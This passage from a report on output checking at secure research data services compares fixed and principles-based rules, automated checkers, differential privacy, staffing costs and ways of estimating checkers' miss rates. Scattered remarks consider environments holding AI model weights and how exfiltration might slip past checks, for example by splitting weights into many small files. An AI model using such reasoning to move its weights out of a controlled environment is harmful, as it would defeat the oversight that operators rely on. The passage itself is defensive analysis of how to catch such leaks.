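Alves and Ritchie report that services prefer fixed rules because they are easier to explain and seem to need fewer and less skilled staff. Alves and Ritchie partly accept the first reason. An agency about to deposit its tax records wants to know what will protect them, and "no cell below 10" is much more reassuring than "our staff will use their judgement". Alves and Ritchie consider this reassurance partly false because a threshold misses many problems. They are right, but a service still has to persuade agencies to deposit their data.

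Fixed rules also let researchers design a study knowing which tables they will be able to publish, and expect the same answer as anyone else who submits the same table. When checkers have discretion, the answer may depend on who is on duty or on how well the researcher argues. Ritchie recognises that researchers might also browbeat a poorly prepared team into accepting lower and lower standards. He wants the service to keep the final say and to have its rules reviewed independently from time to time.

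In its *Guidelines for microdata environment output* (2026), Statistics Netherlands defends strict rules on practical grounds. It requires at least 10 people or firms behind every cell, and no cell of a frequency table may hold more than 90% of its row or column. It never releases plots of regression residuals, which Alves and Ritchie would treat as repeaters if the researcher asked for an exception. The office says it is deliberately cautious because looser rules would force researchers to supply much more background with each output. Two checkers apply the same criteria to everyone. They usually don't know the project and can't know every dataset in detail, so a test that needs little context suits them.

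Even so, Statistics Netherlands allows exceptions. The researcher has to prove that the output poses no disclosure risk and get explicit permission before submitting it. This is close to a principles-based system, but stricter. It seems a good compromise, since the threshold stays high, the exceptions are official, and the checkers don't have to negotiate during a review.

Fixed rules have another advantage in an environment that holds model weights. A researcher trying to smuggle something out can invent a convincing reason for an exception, but a fixed limit on file size applies whatever reason she gives.

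### Automatic decisions in Norway and Luxembourg

Fixed rules also let a computer do the checking. Ritchie acknowledged that his own approach leaves little room for this, so the checkers' workload grows with the amount of research.

Statistics Norway and the Norwegian Centre for Research Data built microdata.no, a service that fully automates output checking. Alves and Ritchie describe how it worked in 2020. Researchers sent in their analyses, and the computer made every release decision immediately. It refused any type of output for which it had no rule. The rules were very strict, with an initial minimum of 1,000 observations for tables, but users liked the service, apparently because they got an answer at once and could try something else. Of the four classes, microdata.no had only runners and aliens, and its operators used the aliens to decide which rules to add next.

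A minimum of 1,000 would rule out most research on rare diseases. Statistics Norway could probably accept this restriction because it also ran a conventional data centre where researchers could work on the full records. The rule would be much harder to defend at a service without that alternative.

LISSY, which gives researchers access to the Luxembourg Income Study and its sister study of wealth, leaves some decisions to people. The server applies simple rules to the code a researcher submits, then runs the job, refuses it or sets it aside for a member of staff. Because staff can review jobs, the rules can be less strict than Norway's. The system encourages users to rewrite their code instead of waiting for a review, which keeps down the number of users whose code repeatedly needs one. It handled 73,000 jobs in 2018 with a small staff.

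LISSY still works in much the same way. LIS (2025), the data centre that runs it, released version 10.0 in November 2025 with a new icon that shows users when a job is waiting for manual review because it might output individual records. The figure of 73,000 jobs is good evidence that automatic screening can handle large numbers, but it doesn't show how many harmful outputs got through. Alves and Ritchie also don't report how many jobs a person reviewed.

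### The US Census Bureau and formal privacy

The US Census Bureau lets outside researchers use its confidential data in Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs). As FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023) explains, the bureau's Disclosure Review Board checks that outputs follow the rules, and trained officers can release most outputs on its behalf. If the rules don't fit an output, the officer has to take it to the board. Outputs with small cells, unusual methods or estimates for only part of a state often go to the board, according to FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024).

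The American system has exceptions too, but an officer who can't approve an output under the rules can't make an exception on her own. A researcher will find it harder to persuade a board through persistence than the officer she deals with regularly, though she will wait longer for an answer. The bureau also insists that researchers document every required step, even when the real risk is low. It wants to avoid the appearance of disclosure as well as disclosure itself, because people who believe their answers have leaked may stop responding to surveys.

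One of the bureau's rules would be very hard to replace with judgement. Researchers have to keep a running count of the estimates they have released from each sample, and a request that takes the total near a limit needs the board's approval. This is because an attacker with enough estimates from the same records may be able to reconstruct the records. A checker who looks at one harmless table at a time can't see the estimates accumulating, and would also miss someone taking out a model's weights in small pieces.

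In 2023 the bureau told researchers that it was moving towards methods with a mathematical proof of protection. The best known is differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that no single person's data can change them much. Suppose two datasets, D and D′, are identical except that one contains one extra person. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

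Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

If ε is 0.1, adding one person to the data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. If the service releases a second result with the same ε, the combined limit is 0.2, or about 22%. The guarantee holds whatever a reader already knows, so a checker doesn't have to guess what a neighbour or journalist might find out.

This is a fixed rule in its purest form, and it makes the counts less accurate. A standard way of protecting a table of counts at ε = 0.1 adds an average error of about 10 to each cell. In the diabetes table, that would hardly affect the count of 684 men with neither diagnosis nor marker, but it would obscure the count of two diagnosed men without the marker. A larger ε would mean less noise and weaker protection, and the mathematics doesn't determine which value a service should choose.

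The Census Bureau used differentially private noise after the 2020 census, but in June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned adding noise to any new statistical product from the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies now have to reduce the detail in their tables, for instance by rounding or merging groups, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. A department spokesperson, quoted in NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), argued that "indiscriminate use" of noise had undermined confidence.

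Many specialists disagree. Dwork (2026) wrote in *An American privacy emergency*, a post that other leading researchers co-signed, that the order takes the agencies back to techniques from the early 1970s. She expects less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) describes an August conference session where the bureau's leaders confirmed that they read the ban as covering formal privacy methods. The leaders called the balance between accuracy, detail and confidentiality a policy question. Several audience members accepted that, but objected that the order also dictates the method, which they thought experts should choose.

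The order doesn't apply to outside researchers' reports from the data centres. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says these researchers may use other methods if they add a disclaimer that the views are their own. The methods the bureau described to them in 2023 were mostly the older ones anyway, such as thresholds and rounding.

### Which regime is cheaper or safer?

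Much of the literature on this choice comes from people who favour the principles-based approach. The UK Office for National Statistics devised that approach, and Ritchie worked there when he wrote his paper on soft rules. The arguments may still be right, but nobody with a stake in fixed rules seems to have examined them as carefully.

The evidence on cost is limited. Alves and Ritchie write that around 2008 to 2010 the office's research facility was "reportedly" releasing more outputs for more researchers than comparable European facilities, at a much lower staff cost. Their sources are conversations in an expert group and presentations by people who ran such facilities. Ritchie also reports that results came out much faster after the office introduced its approach, but he credits this to training the researchers. A rules-based service could train its researchers too, so the improvement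 is only weak evidence for the value of exceptions.

Alves and Ritchie conclude only that no solid evidence shows principles-based checking to be more expensive, which is a more modest claim than their argument suggests. There is no solid evidence that it is cheaper either, and they accept that microdata.no and LISSY are very efficient. In the efficient services, researchers quickly learn what will pass and adjust their requests, whichever regime they work under.

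The claim that principles-based checking is safer rests on reasoning. Testing it would require counting the harmful outputs that services with similar data released under each regime, and Alves and Ritchie offer no such count. The argument is plausible for careless mistakes, because a threshold of 10 leaves more room for error than a threshold of three. But every exception reduces that margin, and the checker who grants it has usually just read the researcher's strongest argument for it. A service could find out how much this matters by having a second person, who hasn't seen the researcher's argument, review a sample of granted exceptions.

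Alves and Ritchie also concede that ad hoc checking may need the fewest resources for a service with few requests, since it takes little planning and staff can learn on the job. A new environment holding model weights would probably have few requests at first, so its operators may be tempted to work this way. At that volume, writing down each exception and the reason for it would take little effort and would give them precedents to turn into rules when requests increased.

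## Staffing, turnaround time and cost

OpenSAFELY also started with few requests, receiving fewer than 10 a month in 2021 but more than 40 a month by late 2022, mainly because more projects had joined the platform. The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* gives a good idea of the work involved in the 447 requests that arrived between July 2021 and October 2022.

### Minutes per request

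The median request contained five files, and three quarters contained fewer than 13. File counts are a poor guide to the work because a file may hold anything from a small table to a full report. The Bennett Institute therefore asked reviewers to log the time they spent on 75 requests between August and October 2022. About 55% of the reviews took less than 10 minutes, and about 95% took less than 30.

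Only about four of the 75 reviews can have lasted 30 to 40 minutes, but these accounted for just over 30% of all reviewer time. If each took 40 minutes, they took 160 minutes together, so all 75 reviews probably took around 530 minutes, or seven minutes each on average. This is a rough estimate from rounded percentages, but the average was probably under 10 minutes. It isn't clear whether each logged time covers one reviewer or both.

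A service planning its staffing should allow more than that. Suppose it receives 40 requests a month, each review takes 15 minutes, and two people check every request:

40 requests × 15 minutes × 2 checkers = 1,200 minutes = 20 staff hours.

That is about an eighth of a full-time job. The table shows the results under other assumptions, using an invented cost of £40 an hour for salary and overheads.

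| Arrangement for 40 requests a month | Staff hours | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers, nothing sent back | 20 | £20 |
| Two checkers, 10 requests sent back and reviewed again | 25 | £25 |
| The same, but the second checker sees only what the first has passed | 22.5 | £22.50 |
| Two half-time posts reserved for checking | 160 | £160 |

The third row shows that the sequential check Green and colleagues recommend saves little unless the first checker rejects many requests. The arrangement in the last row costs far more because the service pays people to be available even when there is nothing to read. A new service with five requests a month would pay £1,280 per request under that arrangement.

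This may explain why people in the field call checking expensive even though most reviews are short. DARE UK, a British programme that funds work on secure data services, describes review by two expert staff as "a significant expense" in *SACRO*, and its *SOCRATES* page calls manual checking "often slow and expensive". Both pages promote projects to automate part of the work, so DARE UK has a reason to stress the cost, and neither page gives a cost per request.

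OpenSAFELY keeps checkers available by sharing the work among many people. By late 2022 it had trained more than 40 checkers, including collaborators at two other universities. Forty requests a month, with two reviews each, means 80 reviews, or about two per person if everybody took part. That gives good cover for holidays, but nobody gets much practice.

OpenSAFELY's times may also be shorter than other services can expect. Its researchers all work with health records, and it limits what they can submit. A service that holds business data as well also has to check for dominant firms, and one that accepts whole papers has to read the text.

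### Days per request

OpenSAFELY aimed to answer every request within seven days. It did so for 91% and answered 49% within two days. Other services have been slower.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) runs the Secure Research Service, one of the largest secure research data services in Britain. According to ONS, it had 868 current projects in July 2026, and 254 projects had started in the previous 12 months. It has over 6,000 accredited researchers, of whom about 1,900 are working on a project at any one time, according to ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025). Two checkers have to review every output independently, according to DARE UK's *SOAR*.

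| Service | Date | What it told researchers to expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSAFELY | July 2021 to October 2022 | 7 days | 91% answered in time |
| ONS | Before May 2023 | 5 working days | No figure given |
| ONS | November 2023 | At least 10 working days | Average of nearly 15 |
| Honest Broker Service | February 2026 | Up to 20 working days for final outputs, 5 for abstracts and outputs from its safe haven | No figure given |

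The November 2023 figures come from *Service updates*, a bulletin in which ONS apologised for the delays and blamed high demand. ONS was also preparing to move researchers to a new platform at the time. In 2024 it moved to a single level of clearance, partly to speed up checking, so the 15-day average may no longer hold.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Data Sharing and Linkage for the Public Good* (2024) says that users of one unnamed secure environment reported much longer waits for both data and output approval. One organisation said this had discouraged it from applying there again. Some researchers also had to submit full reports, when previously the relevant sections had been enough.

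Output checking is still a small part of the total delay. According to ONS, projects in the year to September 2026 took an average of 56 working days to get approval, including time spent with the researchers, and another 33 to get their data. A researcher who waits three weeks for a table may already have waited four months to start work. But the earlier delays happen once per project, while each request has to be checked, and OpenSAFELY's projects made an average of about five requests each. The median was two, so a minority of projects made most of the requests.

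### Why a ten-minute review takes a week

A busy queue doesn't explain waits this long on its own. In the simplest textbook model of a queue with one checker, the average wait before a review begins is

wait = review time × u / (1 − u),

where u is the share of the checker's working time that reviews take up. With 15-minute reviews, requests wait an hour on average if the checker is busy 80% of the time, and nearly five hours if she is busy 95% of the time. Both are less than a working day.

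The model applies only if somebody is always working on the queue, but checkers often have other duties. If two colleagues review requests only on Tuesday and Thursday mornings, a request that arrives on Thursday afternoon waits until Tuesday, even if the review takes ten minutes. The formula also stops working once requests arrive faster than the team can review them. The backlog then grows every week until demand falls or the service adds staff.

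Queries to the researcher lengthen the wait. ONS says that when it had a five-day limit, the five days restarted whenever a researcher answered a query. If the checker asked for a missing count on the fifth day, the researcher took three days to find it, and the checker took another five, the researcher would wait 13 working days even though the service met its limit both times. OpenSAFELY's figures can also understate the total wait, because they measure the time to the first response, not to the release of the files. A request sent back for rounding may need two or three responses.

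Data owners such as government departments may also insist on seeing results before publication. Green and colleagues report that this can badly disrupt a service because it has little control over how long the owners take. They advise finding out whether the owner can refuse an output or only comment on it, and whether it is looking for confidentiality problems, improper use of the data or findings it doesn't like. They prefer the owner to give only advice, by an agreed deadline. An owner with the power to refuse will probably be more cautious than the service, since few people outside data services know how to check research outputs.

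The hardest requests also have to wait for the few people who can judge them. Green and colleagues describe three standards of staffing. A team at the lowest standard can handle routine outputs but has to find expertise elsewhere for anything else. An acceptable team has at least one member who can deal with most outputs, and an ideal team has more than one, with time for other work. If a team has only one such expert, every difficult request stops when that person is on holiday.

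Services can hire outside checkers now that checkers can log in remotely, but a contractor paid per decision can earn more by rejecting everything that isn't obviously safe. The service would also not build its own expertise. Green and colleagues recommend outsourcing only for skills that a service very rarely needs.

They also report that data service staff repeatedly stressed the importance of good software for managing requests. It should let a checker record a decision and notify the researcher in one step, and show whether a request is waiting for the service or for the researcher. This stops requests from being forgotten, though it doesn't make checkers read faster.

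### Setting a target

Green and colleagues advise services to set targets according to how long the work should take, regardless of their current staffing. In their example, a service can answer 85% of requests in one day and a more complicated 10% in three days. The remaining 5% need new thinking or a second opinion, and nobody can predict how long they will take.

The service can still promise a response to every request within three days, because for the hardest 5% it can write to explain that it needs more time. The expected time to a first response is then

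0.85 × 1 day + 0.15 × 3 days = 1.3 days.

Green and colleagues suggest an internal target of two days, which leaves some room for holidays and illness within the three days promised to researchers for a response. Individual requests can miss the internal target, since it is meant to help managers see whether the team has enough people.

Green and colleagues warn against promising three weeks to be safe and usually answering sooner, because response times tend to rise towards whatever the service has promised. One reason is that a team that takes nine days to answer has trouble asking for more staff if the promise is ten, since it is still meeting its target. A longer promise also does not clear a backlog.

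They cite no figures for this effect. ONS's average did rise to nearly 15 days after it began asking for at least 10, but demand was already high, and the backlog probably led it to ask for more time. The advice is still sensible even if the effect is small, because a promise of 20 days doesn't help researchers plan when the service normally takes four.

A service can always keep the three-day promise by sending holding replies, so it should publish the time from submission to final release alongside the time to first response. Green and colleagues list time to final release as a possible measure. The service should also separate the days a request spent with its own staff from those spent with the researcher or a data owner.

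A few very slow cases can distort an average. ONS took 33 working days on average to provide data, but the median was 17. To avoid this distortion, Green and colleagues would leave the hardest 5% of requests out of the regular figures. Reporting the median and listing unfinished hard cases separately would be better, because leaving them out would give the service little incentive to finish them.

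### Reducing the work

Researcher training is the best supported of the cheaper alternatives to checking everything thoroughly. Green and colleagues write that it makes checking significantly more effective, though they don't give a figure, and Ritchie credited it with speeding up the release of results at ONS. Nearly half of OpenSAFELY's rejections are due to poor preparation, which training could reduce.

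Training may save a modest amount of staff time. In the worked example, preventing all 10 resubmissions would save 5 of the 25 hours. The researchers would gain more, because 10 of them would avoid a second wait.

Interactive teaching seems to work best for persuading researchers that the rules matter, and Green and colleagues see little difference between teaching in person and online. Written material may be enough for teaching the disclosure rules themselves, although Green and colleagues were still waiting for the results of a review when they wrote the guide in 2024. They suggest going over the rules again shortly before a researcher's first request. Services can also share a course. For example, OpenSAFELY relies on Safe Researcher Training, an ONS course that was designed for users of other services, according to the Bennett Institute.

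For researchers who refuse to learn from training, Green and colleagues recommend moving quickly to compulsory retraining or loss of access, arguing that these researchers waste resources that other projects need. In its procedures, the Honest Broker Service similarly asks researchers not to submit test results or tables it has already cleared, because checking them takes staff away from other projects.

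A service can also check for fewer things. Many services, including ONS, check whether an output fits the approved project, but Green and colleagues doubt that this achieves much. They know of two cases where researchers requested outputs outside their project, and in both the subject was obviously different. In a study of low pay, by contrast, a checker could hardly object to a table on wages, training, benefits, commuting or housing. They recommend only asking the researcher to confirm that the output is within scope, with an occasional review if there is evidence of a problem. They would also leave the quality of the statistics to the researcher, partly because researchers may take less care if they think someone else will catch their mistakes.

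Researchers could also sort their own requests. If a researcher submits 12 ordinary tables with one unusual graph, the tables may have to wait for the expert who can judge the graph. If the tables are sent separately, a junior checker can release them the same day. Green and colleagues think this could save time for both researchers and checkers, but in 2024 they knew of no service that required it or trained researchers to do it, so there are no results to judge it by. Someone would have to check that requests submitted as routine were routine, particularly if researchers learned that these received less attention.

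ERICA, an Australian platform for building secure research environments, moves output checking from the central service to the research project. As *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)* explains, the researcher declares that the files are safe, and a "project controller" reviews them before release. The platform logs the decision and keeps a copy of every exported file. This probably costs the platform very little, and the controller knows the data better than an outside checker would. But the project's chief investigator usually appoints the controller, who may therefore be approving results that the chief investigator is eager to publish. The saved copies make it possible to investigate a bad release later, but not to reverse it.

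In the worked example, checking a random sample of one request in ten, instead of every request, reduces staff time from 20 hours a month to 2. Green and colleagues consider random sampling reasonable for a service with very few resources, even though its effectiveness is unknown.

Some of the risk can be calculated. If a service checks a share p of its outputs, and checkers recognise every harmful one they see, the chance of catching at least one of k harmful outputs is

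1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a service checks a random 10% of outputs, a single harmful output has a 90% chance of leaving unchecked. A researcher who sends out 10 harmful outputs has a 65% chance of being caught at least once, but several will probably have left by then. Sampling can therefore reveal careless habits, which the service can address with training, but it is much weaker against someone who needs to get only one file out.

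Services limit how much researchers can take out. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted outputs policy* makes researchers responsible for keeping outputs from being "excessive in size", and ONS asks project coordinators to keep them "proportionate". Both terms leave the amount to judgement, but OpenSAFELY also sets fixed limits of 16 MB per file and 5,000 rows per table. These limits reduce how much checkers have to read, but it is unknown how much they reduce disclosure.

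A size limit does little to protect personal records unless someone also reads the files. If one patient's record takes up 100 bytes, a 16 MB file can hold 160,000 records, and a table of 5,000 rows could hold 5,000. A limit would be a much greater obstacle to someone stealing model weights, since a two-terabyte file would have to be split into 125,000 files of 16 MB each.

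## How often checkers are wrong, and how to find out

The formula for random sampling assumed that checkers recognise every harmful output they see, but they miss some, and no secure data service appears to have published how often. Anyone relying on output checking, for health records or for model weights, has to use indirect evidence or collect their own data.

### Misses and false refusals

A checker can be wrong in two ways. The miss rate is the share of unsafe outputs that she lets through, and the false-refusal rate is the share of safe outputs that she blocks. Suppose a service receives 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are unsafe, and its checkers miss 20% of the unsafe ones and block 5% of the safe ones:

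| | Released | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Safe | 931 | 49 | 980 |
| Total | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |

The checkers judge 95% of safe outputs correctly, but three quarters of their refusals are still mistakes because safe outputs are so much more common than unsafe ones. The 935 releases include four unsafe outputs that the checkers missed. An infallible expert who rechecked 100 of those releases at random would have a 64% chance of finding none of the four.

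Services hear about false refusals when researchers complain, argue for an exception or send the table back with an explanation. They don't hear about all of them, because a researcher may merge a few cells to save time even if the original table was harmless. But hardly anyone has a reason to report a miss. The researcher has the table she wanted, the patient doesn't know he is in it, and a reader who recognises him has no need to tell the service.

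Green and colleagues think checkers may have an incentive to protect too much, and that managers will find this hard to monitor because the decisions are subjective. They also write that the evidence so far suggests checking doesn't block enough useful research to harm the public, but they give no false-refusal rate.

It isn't always clear what should count as an error. A count of eight breaks a threshold of 10, but perhaps nobody could identify any of the eight people. Jim Smith, who led the main British project on checking software, wrote in an abstract for a United Nations (2025) meeting that output disclosure control "has developed largely by consensus". An error rate based on such rules measures how well checkers apply them, not how often they expose someone. A service that measures its errors should record separately whether an output broke a rule and whether a reader could plausibly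 have learned something about a person.

### What is known about errors and breaches

Ritchie remarks that the vast majority of candidates in one exam failed to spot a saturated regression. This is the closest thing to a measured miss rate, but it covers one rare problem under exam conditions, so it is weak evidence of how often checkers miss problems in ordinary tables.

Green and colleagues based their guide partly on a 2024 meeting of 20 people from 15 organisations, so they were well placed to hear of any figures. They report little evidence or agreement on what services should measure. One suggestion from the meeting was to count outputs that one checker missed and another caught, which would be a good start.

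The organisations that signed SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023) had already called for services to monitor the error rates of both people and software, and to use the results when planning further automation. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, lists the Office for National Statistics (ONS) and OpenSAFELY among the organisations that had agreed to adopt the statement by the end of October 2023.

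The statement suggests two measures, the number of incidents and how often the first checker stops an output. Both are easy to collect, but neither is an error rate. Incidents include only the misses that somebody noticed. The number of outputs stopped depends mostly on how well researchers prepare their requests. In the example above, checkers who halved their miss rate would refuse 67 outputs instead of 65, and a single badly prepared request could hide that difference.

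There also seems to be no well-documented case in which a checker cleared an output and someone then used it to identify a person. Most of the known failures happened elsewhere:

- **Nobody checked the file.** This is what happened at UK Biobank.
- **The service required a check but could not enforce it.** *The challenges of replication* describes a health data environment, the GMCR, where another analyst had to check results before export. No technical barrier stopped a researcher from skipping this step, and the operators relied on training. They planned to enforce independent checks in the next version.
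- **Researchers published too early.** Green and colleagues report regular mistakes at services with two stages of clearance, where researchers showed final results in public before the second check.

None of these cases shows how well checkers judge what they see, so counting them as checkers' errors would make checking look worse than it is. They still belong in a service's overall record, because leaving them out would make the service look safer than it is.

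The SACRO statement describes outputs as the lowest of the five risks in the Five Safes. This may well be right for honest research, where most results are averages or coefficients over many people. But a lack of known breaches is weak evidence for it, because services would probably not hear of a breach through a cleared table.

### Estimating what two checkers missed

A service where two people check everything independently can estimate how many problems both of them overlooked. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, return them, and count how many fish in the next catch are marked.

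Suppose checkers A and B review the same outputs without consulting each other. A flags 40 problems and B flags 35, and 28 problems are on both lists. B therefore found 28 of A's 40, or 70%. If she also found 70% of all the problems there were, her 35 must be 70% of 50. The general formula is

estimated total = A's problems × B's problems / shared problems = 40 × 35 / 28 = 50.

Together they found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 different problems, so about three got past both. By this estimate A missed 20% of the problems, B missed 30% and the pair missed 6%.

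With numbers this small, chance alone makes the estimate imprecise. A rough 95% range for the total runs from 47, the number already found, to about 54. Someone also has to confirm that the flagged problems are real, because false alarms usually appear on only one list and push the estimate up.

The bigger difficulty is that the method assumes that a problem A misses is no harder than average for B to find. In practice some problems are obvious and others subtle, and both checkers will tend to miss the subtle ones. The following numbers give exactly the same totals for A and B as before:

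| | Problems | A finds | B finds | Both find | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Subtle | 44 | 16 | 11 | 4 | 21 |
| Total | 68 | 40 | 35 | 28 | 21 |

The service would still estimate three missed problems when there were 21. It can correct this by making a separate estimate for each kind of problem. For the subtle ones, the formula gives 16 × 11 / 4 = 44, which is right. Low counts, missing complements and dominant firms would be sensible categories to start with.

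Sorting problems by kind doesn't help with those that neither checker can recognise. If both checkers took the same course and it didn't cover saturated regressions, neither will list them and the estimate will leave them out. The estimate will also leave out any output that reveals information about someone only when combined with a table from another project that neither checker has seen.

High agreement between checkers can be misleading for the same reason. *Nothing to See Here* (2026) is a study of documents written by language models, which sometimes contain leftover sentences that disclose something about how the text was revised. Two experienced annotators looked for such sentences in 375 documents and agreed on 365. Their kappa was 0.94. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement:

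kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

This is very good agreement, and it suggests that people can apply a clear definition consistently. But two checkers can agree and both be wrong. If 2% of outputs are unsafe and two checkers approve everything, they agree every time and miss every unsafe output.

The estimate also fails if the second checker knows what the first one decided. Suppose B reads A's comments before she starts, and her 35 problems now include 33 of A's. The formula gives a total of about 42, which is also the number the two checkers found. The review therefore looks almost complete, but the overlap is high because B looked where A's comments directed her.

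In a sequential check, B sees only what A has passed, so no problem can be on both lists and the formula can't be used. The service learns only how many extra problems B found. In the original example, A missed 10 problems, and an independent B would find seven of them. If B trusts A and reads quickly, she might find only four. The service would then see B finding fewer problems and might conclude that A was doing better work. A service that checks in sequence could have both people review a small random sample independently, which would give it the figures it needs with little extra work.

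ONS and OpenSAFELY already use independent reviews. They could estimate how often checkers are wrong from their own records, if those records show what each checker flagged before the two talked. A service whose platform keeps a copy of every exported file, as ERICA does, could also give old releases to a new checker who doesn't know they were cleared.

### How ACRO and SACRO check an output

Software can eliminate some errors. The SACRO project (semi-automated checking of research outputs) produced two free programs for this. ACRO tests outputs as the researcher creates them, and the SACRO viewer shows the results to the checker.

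Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, explain how this works. The researcher analyses the data with her usual commands in Python, R or Stata. When she is happy with a table, she repeats the command with "acro" in front of it. ACRO then does the following:

1. It builds the table from the original records and counts the people behind each cell.
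2. It compares these counts with the service's threshold. For totals it also tests whether a few large contributors dominate, and for regressions it checks the residual degrees of freedom.
3. It marks the output as a pass, a fail or in need of review, and gives its reasons.
4. If the output fails, the researcher can let ACRO hide or round the risky cells, redesign the table, or keep it and write an exception request.

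The service sets the thresholds, which can differ between datasets, in a short text file. At the end of the session, ACRO saves the outputs the researcher chose, with the test results and her comments. The checker opens them in the viewer, which highlights the cells that caused concern and records the checker's decision.

ACRO should nearly eliminate the kind of miss in which a tired checker overlooks a count of seven in a table of 400 cells. It also has the underlying records, so it can test for dominance, which a human checker often can't do because she sees only the total. And it applies the same test to everyone, so two researchers with the same table get the same result.

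A pass from ACRO means only that the output met the minimum tests. The version Preen and colleagues describe doesn't check for differencing between tables, partly because it examines each command as it runs and would have to find all earlier outputs to compare them. It also can't determine whether a zero was the only possible value, which would make it harmless. Researchers can attach files that ACRO doesn't support, such as text or unusual analyses, but a person has to check these as before.

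Software can introduce errors of its own. A program with the wrong rule affects every table it checks at every service that installs it, whereas a human checker who misremembers the rule affects only her own decisions. Definitions of the dominance test, for example, differ. Preen and colleagues describe a version that adds up all contributions except the three largest and divides by the largest, while Lowthian and Ritchie leave out only the two largest. Lowthian and Ritchie's total for four paper firms scored about 10% on their version, but it scores only 2 / 48, or about 4%, when the third firm is also left out. A 5% limit would therefore allow the total under Lowthian and Ritchie's definition and block it under the one Preen and colleagues describe.

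Some problems appeared only when people began using the programs in earnest. Elizabeth Green, a member of the team, reports that SACRO failed for some users with old versions of their statistical software. It also couldn't interpret a common Stata command that creates new variables and runs a regression in one step, so the team asked researchers to do this in two steps. A failure like this is fairly safe because everyone notices it, but a command that ran and produced the wrong count would be more dangerous.

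Green and colleagues see replacing one of the two checkers for routine outputs as the main purpose of such a tool. They acknowledge that a service may want a person to check the tool's work at first. If the remaining checker comes to trust the tool's green ticks, the service has another sequential check with an overconfident second reviewer. The scheme also assumes that researchers can't edit the test results. A service may try to ensure this through training or technical means. Training would be enough for honest researchers, but in an environment that holds model weights, the tool would have to run where the researcher can't alter it.

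### Trials of software against people

Staff at the Grampian Data Safe Haven, a Scottish service for health data, tested the SACRO software on past projects, using real project data and files that researchers had already submitted. They compared the results with human checking to see whether SACRO could do a first check and whether it highlighted problems as well as people did. They concluded that it "met the accuracy of a human output checker", in a case study included in the report by Smith and colleagues.

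The case study doesn't report how many outputs the staff tested, how many were unsafe or what the checkers and SACRO each missed, so the conclusion could rest on hundreds of tables or a handful. It used past decisions as the benchmark, so a problem that both the original checkers and SACRO overlooked would count as a success. The staff also found that the software covered too few of the more complex analyses that researchers do in R. The result is encouraging for routine tables, but it doesn't show how much risk another service would take by replacing a checker.

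ONS then ran a larger trial called SOAR, which began in early 2025 with £46,760 of funding. One aim was to compare how well the software and the existing manual checks identified disclosure risks. According to DARE UK's *SOAR making research output checking faster and safer*, the team got the Python version and the viewer working at ONS but had compatibility problems with Stata and R. Three outside organisations agreed to try the tools.

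DARE UK announced the final reports of SOAR and five related projects in mid-2026. Its summary focuses on organisational barriers to wider use and lists no error rate for people or software. Another trial, SOCRATES, was testing semi-automated checks at the UK Data Service's secure laboratory and was due to finish in October 2026. Its planned outputs include evidence on whether services can adopt the software without weakening security, which would be hard to show without counting what the checks miss.

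Psychology offers a comparison with actual numbers. A program called statcheck finds statistical results in published papers and recalculates them to look for mistakes. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* compares the results that statcheck extracted from a set of papers with those that researchers had extracted by hand:

| Who found the statistic | Number |
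|---|---|
| Both | 712 |
| Only people | 436 |
| Only statcheck | 63 |

Statcheck found 62% of the statistics that people found, and people found 92% of those that Statcheck found. These figures cover only finding a statistic, not judging whether it was correct. The formula for two checkers suggests that both overlooked about 39 more, but the misses were far from random. Statcheck couldn't read results in tables or in an unusual format, while people left out some results that appeared in other parts of a paper. Each therefore found some results that the other missed, which is the best argument for using software alongside a checker rather than as a replacement.

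Language models could read the text, code and comments that ACRO's fixed tests don't cover. CASD, a French secure data service, has made some progress towards checking such files automatically. Hansen and Rigaud (2025) describe a system that also assesses whether people can read an export, and flags files for staff to review. This test is useful for tables and reports, but a file of model activations would fail it even if it was harmless.

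No data service seems to have published a test of a language model against its own checkers. There is some evidence from medicine, where doctors increasingly use AI systems to write up their consultations. *One note in three* (2026) cites a company's study in which unassisted clinicians found errors in 6.2% of these notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The company had an interest in this result, and some of the additional errors may have been false alarms. But in the paper's main study, which also used language models to find errors, a physician reviewed 21 findings and upheld 20. The physician had a conflict of interest, and the sample was small.

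If these results carry over to output checking, people may miss much more than they realise, and a language model could find some of what they miss. The physician's review shows only that most of the model's findings were correct. Measuring how many errors the model missed would require notes with known errors.

### Rare problems are easier to miss

People also become worse at finding things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for particular objects in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for knives in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

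Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a screening service over nine months. Cancer remained rare in that work, and the radiologists missed 30% of the test cases that had it. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

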